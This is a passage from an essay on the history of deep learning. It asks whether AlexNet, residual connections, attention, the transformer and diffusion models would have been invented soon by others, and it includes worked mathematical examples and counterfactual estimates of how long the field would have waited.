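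In a follow-up post, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy argues that LeCun in 1989 would have found AlexNet's design and training procedure very familiar. He gives most of the credit for 2012 to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and disks bigger and built image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did what he calls the "final assembly". He finds it hard to name any one thing that would have produced AlexNet ten years earlier. LeCun (2019) takes a similar view in *Deep Learning Hardware*, describing research on neural networks as "greatly influenced by the available hardware and software tools".

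The rerun only partly supports Karpathy's view. The 60% improvement came from better training methods, so LeCun lacked ideas as well as computing power in 1989. But slow computers also make ideas harder to find. With a 3,000-fold difference in speed, an experiment that takes a minute today would have taken about two days in 1989, and few people would have tried many variations at that speed.

Understanding AI takes nearly the opposite view and credits three people, Hinton, Huang and Li, who kept going when others told them to stop. The engineers Karpathy credits are the better explanation of why AlexNet did not come in 2002, when GPUs were much slower and nobody could have collected the pictures cheaply. But by 2010 almost everything was in place, and hardware can't explain why only one team used it. How long the breakthrough took after that depended on a few people and what they were willing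 to try.

### How long would the field have waited?

From the first ImageNet contest in 2010 to the third in 2012, other groups had about two years to win with a convolutional network, and none did. If their hazard rate had been constant and their mean delay eight months, the chance of two years without such a win would have been only 5%. A typical wait of a few months, like those between the twin papers on speculative decoding or image captioning, is therefore unlikely. The two years are much weaker evidence about how long the wait could have been.

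If Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had decided against ImageNet in 2011, at least four groups could have taken their place: LeCun's, Cireşan's, Google's, and Bengio's in Montreal. If each had a 20% chance per year of making the breakthrough, the chance that none had succeeded would be 41% after one year, 17% after two and 7% after three. With a 10% chance each, it would be 66%, 43% and 28%. These yearly chances are guesses, but the real ones were almost certainly rising. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and each new generation of GPUs made a rival's job easier.

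A newcomer would also have needed time. Krizhevsky took about a year, even though he was an exceptional programmer and already had much of the code. Without him, the breakthrough would probably have come one to three years later, most likely around 2014.

The delay would have been longer if the three had never worked on neural networks at all. The field would also have lacked the 2009 speech results, dropout, the public advice to buy GPUs, and Hinton's part in the funding that sustained it. A delay of three to six years then seems more plausible, though this estimate is much rougher because so much else would have changed.

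Without ImageNet, someone else would have needed a reason to build a dataset of that size. The success in speech recognition gave companies such as Google that reason, and they had the money and the pictures. If one of them had started between 2011 and 2014, spent two years on the labelling, as Li did, and another year on the network, the result would have come between 2014 and 2017, two to five years later than it did.

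Without ImageNet, the breakthrough might also have persuaded fewer people. A company could have kept its dataset private, and the field had paid little attention when Cireşan's neural networks won on small public datasets. AlexNet convinced its opponents partly because they had entered the same contest and lost. Speech recognition would have suffered much less without ImageNet, since the large companies had begun switching to neural networks by 2010 using their own data.

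## How many times were residual connections invented?

AlexNet had eight layers of weights. The best networks in the 2014 ImageNet contest had 19 and 22, and the 2015 winner, ResNet, had 152. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made this depth possible. Seven months before the ResNet paper, a group in Switzerland published a similar design, the Highway network. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the group, traces the principle back to a student's 1991 thesis.

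### Why deep networks were hard to train

The backward pass multiplies the slopes of successive layers together. If each layer multiplies the gradient by 0.9, then after 50 layers it has shrunk to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5% of its original size, and the first layers learn very slowly. This is the vanishing gradient problem. A factor of 1.1 causes the opposite problem, because the gradient grows to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 times its original size.

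A block with a residual connection computes

y = x + F(x)

where F is usually two or three ordinary layers. The slope of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x). For two blocks in a row, with slopes a and b for their F's, the total is (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab. The 1 belongs to the path that skips both blocks, and it stays 1 however many blocks follow. Suppose that each F has a slope of only 0.01. Without the shortcuts, 50 blocks would reduce the gradient to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of its size. With them, the factor is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6. The shortcut is no guarantee, because if every F had a slope of −0.1, each block would multiply the gradient by 0.9 again.

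However, vanishing gradients may not have been what held back deep networks in 2015. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), the ResNet paper, compared ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. Both used batch normalization, a method from earlier that year that rescales the numbers inside a network during training, and their gradients were a healthy size. Yet the deeper network's first guess was wrong 28.5% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the shallower one. The deeper network also did worse on its training pictures, so the problem wasn't that it had memorised them. Training it three times as long did not help.

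This was odd because a 34-layer network can always match an 18-layer one by copying its 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent evidently failed to find a solution that good. A residual block makes it easy to pass the input on unchanged, since the weights in F only have to be zero. When He and colleagues added shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0%, while that of the 18-layer network stayed at 27.9%.

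### From recurrent networks to Highway networks

Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, analysed vanishing gradients in 1991. He was studying recurrent networks, where an error at the end of a 50-step sequence has to travel back through 50 steps, much as it would through 50 layers. According to akmaier's blog post *Five Months in Munich*, Hochreiter's thesis also proposed residual connections with a weight of 1.0 to keep the gradient from vanishing. In a recurrent network, such a connection links a unit to itself at the next step.

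In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built this into Long Short-Term Memory, or LSTM, which became a standard recurrent network. Its memory cell adds new information to its old contents, so the path from old contents to new has a slope of 1. A later version multiplies the old contents by a learned number between 0 and 1, called a gate, so the network can also discard old information.

Ordinary layered networks had shortcuts before 2015 too. Kaiming He and colleagues cite textbooks from the 1990s that describe a direct connection from a network's input to its output. They also cite networks from 2014 with extra classifiers attached to the middle layers, which gave the error a shorter path back through the network. The encyclopedia article *Residual neural network* adds an early language model with "direct connections" and a network whose shortcut had its own randomly initialised weights. These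 designs are related to the residual connection, but they did not carry an unchanged copy of the signal past every few layers of a very deep network.

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, came much closer in May 2015. They took the gates of LSTM and put them between layers:

y = H(x)·T(x) + x·(1 − T(x))

Here H is an ordinary layer and T is a gate with its own weights, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each unit. If a unit's input is 2, H gives 5 and T is 0.1, the output is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. A negative constant in the gate keeps T small at the start of training. With a constant of −3, T is about 0.05, so the layer mostly copies its input. This trick also came from work on LSTM.

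The group trained networks of 10 to 100 layers on handwritten digits. Ordinary networks became much harder to train as they got deeper, but a Highway network with 100 layers fitted the training data about as well as an ordinary one with 10. The paper also mentions an unfinished run with 900 layers. The full version, *Training Very Deep Networks*, by Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, followed at the NeurIPS conference later in 2015. Neither paper includes a test of the design on ImageNet.

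### How ResNet differs

Rearranging the Highway formula gives

y = x + T(x)·(H(x) − x)

so a Highway layer is a residual block in which F(x) happens to be T(x)·(H(x) − x). The relation also works the other way. Srivastava and colleagues first wrote their formula with two separate gates, y = H(x)·T(x) + x·C(x), and a ResNet block is what remains if both gates are always 1. Each design can therefore pass for a special case of the other.

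But the Highway networks that Srivastava and colleagues trained set C to 1 − T, and no fixed value of T turns those into a ResNet. Setting T to 1 removes the shortcut. Setting it to ½ gives the average of x and H(x), whereas ResNet uses their sum. With T at 0.05, the direct path keeps 95% of the signal at each layer, so about 8% remains after 50 layers, while ResNet's direct path keeps all of it. A Highway layer also needs about twice as many weights as a residual layer with the same number of units, because its gate has weights and ResNet's shortcut has none.

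Kaiming He and colleagues entered the 2015 ImageNet contest with a system that averaged the predictions of six residual networks. Allowed five guesses per picture, it got 3.57% of the pictures wrong, compared with 6.66% for the 2014 winner. This comparison overstates ResNet's lead, because other designs had also improved. Two ensembles without residual connections had already reached 4.94% and 4.82% in early 2015, and a Google team came second in the contest with 3.58%, also without them.

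The lead was much clearer in detection, where the task was to find objects in a picture as well as name them. The team's contest slides, *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), give detection scores of 62.1 for their system and 53.6 for the runner-up. The slides list the margin over second place for all five tracks except classification. In a separate test on another collection of pictures, He and colleagues replaced the 16-layer network in an existing detector with a 101-layer ResNet and changed nothing else. The score rose from 21.2 to 27.2.

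### Concurrent work or a special case?

In the ResNet paper, Kaiming He and colleagues describe Highway networks as "concurrent with our work". *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) sets out a timeline that treats ResNet as a special case of the Highway network, with its gates left open.

The word "concurrent" is partly justified. Kaiming He and Jian Sun had already reported in an earlier paper that adding layers can make training worse, so they did not need to learn of the problem from the Swiss group. The argument about copying a shallower network also leads directly to x + F(x), without drawing on LSTM or gates.

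However, seven months is a long gap compared with the zero to three months between the twin papers on speculative decoding and similar ideas. ImageNet (2015) opened the contest for submissions on 2 November, about half a year after the Highway preprint. Kaiming He and colleagues therefore had enough time to read the preprint, remove the gates and train the resulting network. They knew both Highway papers by December, because they cite them and compare results with them. Dated code from Microsoft, where they worked, could show whether their first residual network came before May. Without it, their description of the work as "concurrent" may well be true but is hard to check.

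Schmidhuber is right that very deep layered networks with a shortcut around every layer appeared first in the Highway paper, though he has a personal stake, having supervised Hochreiter and co-written the LSTM and Highway papers. ResNet is a special case of the general Highway formula with two gates, but calling it that understates what He and colleagues found. The Swiss group had presented learned gates as the mechanism that made depth possible, and it was not obvious that a network would do as well without them.

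The count depends on whether the invention is the path with a slope of 1 or the use of that path between layers in very deep networks. The path goes back to recurrent networks in the 1990s. Its use between layers was either invented twice in 2015, or invented once and then simplified.

### Would Highway networks have done the job?

*Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) tested both designs on ImageNet. It replaced the residual blocks in the 50-layer ResNet with Highway blocks and used fewer filters, so that the two networks had about the same number of weights. One version of the Highway network applied an extra nonlinear function in H. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network got wrong with five guesses, averaged over three runs.

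| Network | With batch normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7.17 | 9.40 |
| Highway | 7.53 | 10.03 |
| Highway, extra function | 7.29 | 10.21 |

With batch normalization, the better Highway network was only 0.12 points behind ResNet, less than the variation between runs. The other was 0.36 points behind. Adding shortcuts to the 34-layer network in the ResNet paper cut the same kind of error by more than two points, from 10.0% to 7.8%, so a Highway network would have delivered most of the benefit.

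He's group had reached a different conclusion in a 2016 follow-up paper, where gated shortcuts did much worse. Greff and colleagues attribute this to the gates in that experiment, which used input from a single position in the image while the layers they controlled used input from a wider area. *Weighted Skip Connections are Not Harmful for Deep Nets*, a code release from Srivastava's GitHub account (flukeskywalker), makes the same criticism of the design and includes code for comparing 110-layer networks with gated and ungated shortcuts.

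On one language task, the gates were clearly better. Greff and colleagues put different layers into a small model that predicts the next word and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. Ordinary layers gave 92.6, residual layers 91.3 and Highway layers 79.1. The model had only two Highway layers, so depth wasn't the reason. (This did not settle the matter for language, since transformers use residual connections without gates.)

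The ImageNet comparison has two limitations. The three researchers who ran it had invented Highway networks, so they had good reason to tune them well. They could also copy ResNet's layout, use of batch normalization and training schedule. The experiment therefore shows that the Highway formula was good enough for ImageNet, but not that anyone would soon have built a 50-layer Highway network for it.

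### Other routes to depth

Several groups were working on the same problem in 2014 and 2015. Some trained a network in stages, and others used a trained shallow network to guide a deeper one. Batch normalization and careful initialization, which sets the random starting weights so that signals neither fade nor blow up, were making networks with tens of layers trainable. But the 34-layer network that did worse than its 18-layer counterpart used both, so they were not enough by themselves.

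Later work made more progress without permanent shortcuts. Monti, Tootoonian and Cao (2018), in *Avoiding degradation in deep feed-forward networks by phasing out skip-connections*, started training with shortcuts and gradually removed them, an idea unlikely to have occurred to anyone who didn't already know about shortcuts. In the same year, Lechao Xiao and colleagues at Google trained ordinary convolutional networks with up to 10,000 layers on small images by choosing the starting weights very carefully. Oyedotun, Al Ismaeil and Aouada (2020), in *Why is Everyone Training Very Deep Neural Network with Skip Connections?*, still called networks without shortcuts "absolutely untrainable beyond some depth", which is too strong given Xiao's result. But the extra layers also have to make a network more accurate. Residual connections made very deep networks both trainable and more accurate with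 one addition per block.

### How long would the field have waited without ResNet?

Without ResNet, the basic idea would still have been published just as early, because the Highway paper was already out. By August 2015, Yoon Kim and colleagues had also put Highway layers into the language model that Greff and colleagues later used for their test. The field would have lacked a very deep network that won at ImageNet and was simple enough for everyone to copy.

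Without ResNet, somebody would have had to try a deep Highway network on ImageNet, or drop the gates. Many laboratories could have done so, and the next contest, in autumn 2016, gave them a deadline. But no other group is known to have done it in the seven months before ResNet appeared. If the typical wait had been two months, the chance of nobody doing it in that time would have been only 3%. If it had been a year, the chance would have been 56%. A delay of six months to two years seems reasonable, most likely about one year. Image classification would have been set back less than that, because Google's network came close in 2015, and object detection would have been set back more.

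If the Highway paper had been missing instead, ResNet would have supplied the idea within seven months, unless Kaiming He and colleagues took it from the Swiss group. Without either paper, the wait could have been two or three years. LSTM was already in wide use, so anyone who saw the layers of a deep network as the time steps of a recurrent network could have followed its design, but careful initialization did not produce extremely deep networks until 2018.

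## Would attention and the transformer have come from someone else?

Residual connections soon became part of the transformer, whose main ingredient, attention, also predated it. Gundersen (2025), in *A History of Large Language Models*, points out that the transformer paper's title, *Attention Is All You Need*, suggests that attention was not new. The question therefore needs separate answers for attention and the transformer. Attention had a close rival in 2014, while the transformer had several forerunners but no known independent equivalent.

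### How attention works

Suppose a network is translating a sentence of three English words and has to choose the next French word. It gives each English word a score for how relevant it is at this point, say 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the numbers 10, 20 and 30 stood for the three words, the weighted average would be about 14.2. (Real networks use a list of hundreds of numbers for each word.)

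The weights change smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can train the network to give better scores. If the network picked only the word with the highest score, backpropagation would have no gradient to use. The Gumbel-softmax formula solves the same problem.

The transformer computes its scores from three lists of numbers for each word, called the query, the key and the value. To find how relevant word B is to word A, it multiplies A's query by B's key entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by √d, where d is the length of the lists. The values are what it averages. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into the tables Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

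Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. In the standard transformer, d is 64. If the entries of the queries and keys vary like random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, their products add up to scores with a standard deviation of 8. Scores of 16, 8 and 0 would give the first word 99.97% of the weight, and the slopes would almost vanish. Dividing by 8 turns those scores back into 2, 1 and 0.

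When the queries and keys come from the same sentence, the method is called self-attention. A recurrent network has to finish the 99th word of a text before it can start on the 100th. In a self-attention layer, no word's result depends on another's, so a GPU can compute them all at once. During training, the correct output is already available, so the transformer can learn to predict every word at the same time. The attention weights of later words are set to zero so that it cannot look ahead. When it writes new text, it still has to produce one token after another.

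The drawback is that every word needs a score for every other word, so a text of 1,000 words needs a million scores. This hardly matters for single sentences. On a 40-word sentence, a self-attention layer with 512 numbers per word takes about a thirteenth as many operations as a recurrent layer, according to the formulas in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

### Attention in 2013 and 2014

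The first successful neural translation systems, from 2014, used two recurrent networks. One compressed the English sentence into a single list of numbers, and the other generated the French sentence from that list. The list was the same length for every sentence, and the translations got much worse as sentences got longer.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio removed this bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (September 2014). Their network kept a separate list of numbers for each English word. Before writing each French word, it scored all the English words with a small extra network, turned the scores into weights with softmax, and used them to take a weighted average of the lists.

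They measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. A network with attention still scored 21.5 when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words. A network without attention translated the start of a long sentence about hospital doctors correctly, but at the end it turned "based on his status as a health care worker" into the French for "based on his state of health". The network with attention translated the whole sentence correctly.

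Alex Graves had published something similar a year earlier, in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013). His network turned typed text into handwriting, one pen movement at a time, and needed to know which letter it was writing. It took a weighted sum of the letters, with the weight of the letter at position u given by

φ(u) = Σₖ αₖ exp(−βₖ(κₖ − u)²)

Each term is a bump centred on position κₖ, with βₖ setting its width and αₖ its height. The network learned to slide the bumps along the text. Backpropagation can train this weighted sum, but the weights depend only on each letter's position, and the bumps can only move forward. That is fine for handwriting, but translation requires taking words out of order. To turn "European Economic Area" into "zone économique européenne", a network has to start at the last word and work backwards.

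In October 2014 Graves, Wayne and Danihelka at DeepMind published a much closer match, *Neural Turing Machines*. They gave a network a memory it could read from and write to, and trained it on simple tasks such as copying and sorting. To read, the network produces a key, compares it with every location in the memory to get similarity scores, turns the scores into weights with softmax and takes the weighted average of the contents. Bahdanau and colleagues had used the same operation, except that they computed the scores differently. The DeepMind network could also shift its focus to a neighbouring location, which the translation network could not.

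Memory Networks, which Jason Weston and colleagues published the same month, is a weaker case, though people often list it as a third discovery. *Working Memory Networks* (2018) explains that the original version picked out particular memories instead of averaging over them, and that its trainers had to specify which memories it should pick. In *End-To-End Memory Networks* (March 2015), Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced a version that used a weighted average, but by then they knew both of the other systems, and they described their memory as analogous to Bahdanau's attention.

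### Where did Bahdanau get the idea?

Dzmitry Bahdanau described how he arrived at attention in an email that Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. He was an intern on the translation project at Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, and he doubted that a single list of numbers could hold a sentence. His first idea was to use two cursors, one moving through the English sentence and one through the French. Kyunghyun Cho recognised this as equivalent to the transducer, an earlier model by Graves. Bahdanau's design would have taken too long to build in the remaining weeks of his internship, so he tried cursors that moved in step. He then thought of letting the network learn where to look. He connected this idea with translation exercises at school, in which his eyes went back and forth between the two texts.

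Cho remembers it much the same way. According to SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, Bahdanau arrived one morning with the idea and explained it step by step on paper, and Cho sensed at once that it would work.

Bahdanau recalled seeing the paper on Neural Turing Machines about six weeks after his own came out. He considered its mechanism the same idea, developed for a different reason, and said that the Montreal group had worked independently of it and of Memory Networks. Both papers appeared after his, which supports his account. He was less sure that the work was independent of the handwriting paper, which he thought he might have read while looking for a solution. Bahdanau and colleagues discuss that paper at some length in their own, so they knew of it by the time they published.

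It is harder to tell whether the Montreal paper influenced Graves and colleagues. They name it as an important precursor, alongside Graves's own handwriting model. They had probably been working on their system for months, because the few weeks between the papers left very little time to design a network with a writable memory and test it on a series of tasks. But the softmax over similarities is a small part of that system, and they could have added or changed it late. Even if they did, Graves had been using trainable weighted sums since 2013, so he had little left to discover.

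Both groups, however, moved from the same model, a transducer Graves had invented, to a soft choice of which part of the input to use. Graves had first tried the transducer on handwriting too, and turned to the sliding window after discouraging early results. Bahdanau's cursors amounted to the same transducer. If Graves had never worked on neural networks, the field would not have had the handwriting window or the Neural Turing Machine, and Cho would have had nothing to compare Bahdanau's first idea with.

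The evidence for a near rival is still strong. Without the Montreal paper, the core formula would have been public about a month later. Applying it to translation would have taken longer, because somebody would have had to notice that a method for copying and sorting could also fix the problem with long sentences. But that problem was already well known, and Bahdanau and colleagues trained most of their networks in about five days each, so many laboratories could have tried it. Attention would probably have reached translation three to twelve months later than it did. Bahdanau thought someone else would soon have had the idea without him and Graves, because attention is a natural thing to try once GPUs are fast enough. His modesty makes him easier to believe, as with Hinton's story about LeCun, although ideas also tend to look natural to people who have used them for ten years.

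### Self-attention before the transformer

For the next two years, most researchers added attention to recurrent networks, and some began to apply it within a single sentence. In January 2016 Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata put self-attention into an LSTM so that the network could look back at each word it had already read. In March 2017 Zhouhan Lin and colleagues used self-attention to summarise a sentence as several weighted averages of its words.

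Ankur Parikh and colleagues went further in 2016. Their network used attention without any recurrent network to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Vaswani and colleagues cite it as one of the few exceptions to the usual pairing of attention with recurrence. But it only had to classify a pair of sentences, which is much easier than writing a new one. One of Parikh's three coauthors was Jakob Uszkoreit of Google, who later proposed the transformer. The work is therefore poor evidence that a rival would have arrived at the transformer, because without Uszkoreit the field might well have lacked both.

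Other groups used convolutions so that they could train in parallel. Łukasz Kaiser and Samy Bengio at Google published one such network in 2016, and Nal Kalchbrenner and colleagues at DeepMind published another, ByteNet, in October of that year. The strongest came from Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook in May 2017, a month before the transformer. It also used attention between the two languages, along with learned signals that marked the position of each word. But a convolution covers only a few neighbouring words at a time, so information has to pass through several layers to get from one end of a sentence to the other, whereas a self-attention layer connects any two words in one step.

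Vaswani and colleagues compared the transformer with Facebook's convolutional network on translation. From English to German, the Facebook network had scored 25.2 BLEU. The smaller of two transformers scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training on eight GPUs, with about a third of the computation by their estimate, and the larger one scored 28.4. From English to French, the smaller transformer scored only 38.1, compared with 40.5 for the Facebook network, though it used about one forty-fifth of the computation. The larger one scored 41.8. The convolutional network, which came out a month before the transformer, was therefore a serious rival in speed and quality, but it was a different invention for solving the same problem.

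### What did the transformer combine?

Most of the transformer's parts had appeared in earlier papers.

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Attention from the output to the input | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 |
| Self-attention | Cheng and others, 2016 |
| Scores from multiplying queries by keys | Earlier translation networks |
| Division of the scores by √d | New |
| Several attention calculations side by side in each layer ("heads") | New in this form |
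| Residual connections | Kaiming He and colleagues, 2015 |
| Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a layer | Jimmy Ba and colleagues, 2016 |
| Signals that mark each word's position | Learned version in Gehring and colleagues, 2017; fixed version made of sine waves new |

The new parts were useful, but as with AlexNet, a cruder version could have won too. Vaswani and colleagues tested variations of the smaller model on a separate set of sentences, where the standard version scored 25.8. The score fell by 0.9 points with a single head instead of eight, and by 0.1 with learned position signals instead of sine waves. If the single-head version had lost as much on the main English-to-German test, it would have scored about 26.4, still more than a point ahead of the Facebook network.

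Nobody else had built a complete system that read one sequence and wrote another using self-attention in place of both recurrence and convolution. Vaswani and colleagues claim only that the transformer was the first to their knowledge, but no earlier system has come to light. According to a note in their paper, Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the project. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed the division by √d, the heads and the fixed position signals. The heads and position signals made a modest difference, so the important steps were Uszkoreit's decision to leave recurrence out altogether and the team's work to make that succeed.

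### Was the transformer invented in 1991?

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, an online history that he has since updated several times, claims that he published the first variant of the transformer in March 1991. It belonged to a family that he later called fast weight programmers, and he now calls it the unnormalized linear transformer.

In an ordinary network, the weights stay fixed once training is over. In a fast weight programmer, one network changes the weights of another while it reads. For each input x it produces two lists, a and b, multiplies every entry of a by every entry of b, and adds the resulting table to the fast weights W:

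W ← W + a bᵀ

The second network then computes its output as Wx. The table W works as a short-term memory because each input leaves a trace in it.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show how this relates to attention. If we remove the softmax, the output for a query q is the sum of all the values v, each multiplied by the match between its key k and the query. The order of the multiplications can then be changed:

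Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼᵀq) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q = Wq

Suppose two words have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 5 and 7, and the query is (0.9, 0.1). Attention without softmax gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.2. A fast weight programmer stores 5 × (1, 0) + 7 × (0, 1) = (5, 7) and multiplies that by the query, which also gives 5.2. The two calculations are equivalent, but the fast weight programmer does not need to keep all the earlier words, and its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length. Schmidhuber adds that no journal in 1991 would have accepted a network whose computation grew quadratically.

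The equivalence is correct, but Schmidhuber wasn't the first to publish it. Eight months before the transformer, Ba, Hinton and colleagues showed in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016) that a form of fast weights in a recurrent network is exactly the same as attending to the network's own past states. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), from Schmidhuber's own laboratory, credits them with connecting attention without normalization to the fast weights of the 1990s.

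But the equivalence covers only part of the transformer. The 1991 rule had no softmax, and it applied W to the input itself instead of to a separate query. Softmax lets a network concentrate on one word among hundreds. Without it, the network mixes up keys that are not at right angles to each other, and at most d keys of d numbers each can all be at right angles. Schlag and colleagues tested this by having networks store pairs of keys and values and then look one up. With keys of 64 numbers, a linear version began to make mistakes at about 60 pairs, while softmax attention handled several hundred.

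On real text the difference was smaller. In the same study, a standard transformer scored 27.7 BLEU in translation and a linear one 26.8. In predicting the next word, the standard one had a perplexity of 29.6 and the linear one 33.0 (lower is better). An improved rule for updating the fast weights, which overwrites old values instead of only adding new ones, lowered the linear model's perplexity to 31.5. Linear attention can work quite well, then, but these results relied heavily on the 2017 transformer. The linear models had the layers, heads and residual connections of a modern transformer, and most also kept some normalization. When Schlag and colleagues let the basic linear model carry its memory through whole articles, its perplexity rose above 260, and without the normalization it was over 1,600.

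The use was also different. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that Schmidhuber pointed out in 1993 how to train such a system by backpropagation, but they write that neither he nor Hinton, who had proposed a version in 1987, had implemented the kind of recursion they had in mind. Their reply addresses a narrower claim and leaves Schmidhuber the credit for the 1991 rule, but it shows how far the early work was from a tested system for language. In his email, Bahdanau also treated the work of the 1990s as relevant but said that he had not drawn on it.

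Schmidhuber therefore has a good claim to linear attention but a poor one to the transformer as a whole. Whether the transformer would have been delayed without his work depends more on how much that work influenced it than on how closely the two resemble each other. "Attention Is All You Need" cites his work on LSTM but none of his papers on fast weights, and its route from translation networks to self-attention is easy to follow without them. The transformer would probably have arrived at the same time without his 1991 paper on fast weights. That paper also doesn't guarantee that someone else would have built a transformer soon, since it had already been available for 26 years when the transformer appeared.

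### How long would the field have waited for the transformer?

The case for a near rival is much weaker for the transformer than for attention. Several groups had self-attention and several had networks that trained in parallel, but no other group is known to have combined them into a system for translation. Nearly all the transformer's older parts were available by July 2016, when the paper on layer normalization came out, 11 months before the transformer appeared. If the average wait for another group to publish such a system had been three months, the chance of none appearing in those 11 months would have been only 3%. If the average wait had been a year, the chance would have been 40%.

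The rivals were also concentrated at Google and its sister company DeepMind. Uszkoreit and Kaiser both worked at Google, where Kaiser went from the early convolutional network to the transformer team, and ByteNet came from DeepMind. If the transformer project alone had failed, these people would still have been there, with a strong reason to replace recurrent networks. If none of them had been working on translation, Facebook's group would have been the most likely to develop the transformer. Its system already used parallel training, position signals and attention in every layer of the network that wrote the translation. The group would still have had to replace its convolutions with self-attention, but it had just set a record with convolutions and had little reason to drop them.

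The delay would plausibly have been six months to three years, most likely about eighteen months. The architecture might also have been different, for example using convolutions for nearby words and attention for distant ones. That could have been good enough for translation, where most sentences are short, so researchers might have taken longer to find out how well attention alone works on long texts.

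## How did separate lines of work arrive at diffusion models?

The older parts of the transformer were available for less than a year before somebody combined them. By contrast, *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) fully described the diffusion model, the basis of most modern image generators, but the method had little effect until 2020. In the meantime, researchers who had started from a different problem reached almost the same method. In September and October 2022, three groups published the same simplified version of it.

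### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took their idea from the physics of diffusion, the process by which a drop of ink spreads through water until no trace of its shape is left. They did the same to pictures. At each step, the computer shrinks every pixel value slightly and adds a little random noise:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · z

Here z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution and β_t is a small number that sets the amount of noise. The shrinking keeps the values from growing as noise accumulates. In a later version of the method, β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, after which only about 0.6% of each original pixel value remains.

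A neural network then learns to undo the steps one at a time. Undoing them all at once would be hopeless, because any picture could have ended up as the same noise, but a single small step is much easier to undo. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues relied on a 1949 result that the reverse steps are Gaussian if the forward steps are small and Gaussian, so the network only has to predict a mean and a spread for each step. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise and applies the learned steps one after another, 1,000 of them in most of the 2015 experiments.

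### Following the slope of the data

The other route began with a problem in statistics. Many models give only the relative probability φ(x) of each possible picture x. The actual probability is φ(x) divided by Z, the total of φ over all possible pictures, which takes far too much computation to find. In 2005 Aapo Hyvärinen avoided Z by working with the score, the gradient of the log probability with respect to x. Z has no effect on this gradient because log p(x) = log φ(x) − log Z and Z is the same for every x.

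Hyvärinen's method, score matching, trains a model to match the score of the data, but it needs second derivatives that take too much computation for large networks. In 2011, Pascal Vincent found a way that needs less computation. He added noise to the data and trained the model to match the score of the noisy data, using targets calculated from the added noise.

The score points towards more likely pictures, so a computer can also use it to generate them. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, did this with an old method from physics called Langevin dynamics, which repeats the step

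x ← x + (ε/2) · score(x) + √ε · z

where ε sets the size of the step. The noise z keeps the process from always climbing to the nearest peak.

On its own this worked badly, because a network learns the score only where it has seen data, and a random starting point is far from any real picture. Even with perfect scores, the method got the proportions wrong in a test with two separate clusters, one holding four fifths of the data. Song and Ermon solved both problems by training one network on ten levels of noise. They started generating at the strongest level, where the noisy pictures fill most of the space, and took 100 steps at each level down to the weakest, for a total of 1,000 steps, the same number as in the diffusion model.

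### Why the two methods coincide

Both methods train a network on noisy pictures of the form x_t = a·x₀ + s·e, where x₀ is the original picture and e is standard Gaussian noise. In the diffusion model, a falls towards 0 as s rises towards 1. Song and Ermon kept a at 1 and varied s. For a given x₀, the noisy picture follows a normal distribution with mean a·x₀ and standard deviation s, so its score is

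∇ log p(x_t | x₀) = −(x_t − a·x₀)/s² = −s·e/s² = −e/s

Suppose a pixel has the value 1, a is 0.8, s is 0.6 and e is 0.5. The noisy value is 1.1, and the score is −0.3/0.36, or −0.83, which equals −0.5/0.6.

When the network generates a picture, it doesn't have the original x₀. Many originals could have led to the same x_t, so a network trained on squared errors learns the average of the noise e over all of them. The score of the noisy data is the average of −e/s over the same originals, so multiplying the network's noise prediction by −1/s gives an estimate of the score.

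In June 2020, Ho, Jain and Abbeel noticed this link in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They began with the 2015 model, in which the network predicts the mean of each reverse step. They rewrote the formula so that the network predicts e instead. Their training objective then looked like Song and Ermon's, and their way of generating pictures looked like Langevin dynamics. They counted the equivalence among their main contributions.

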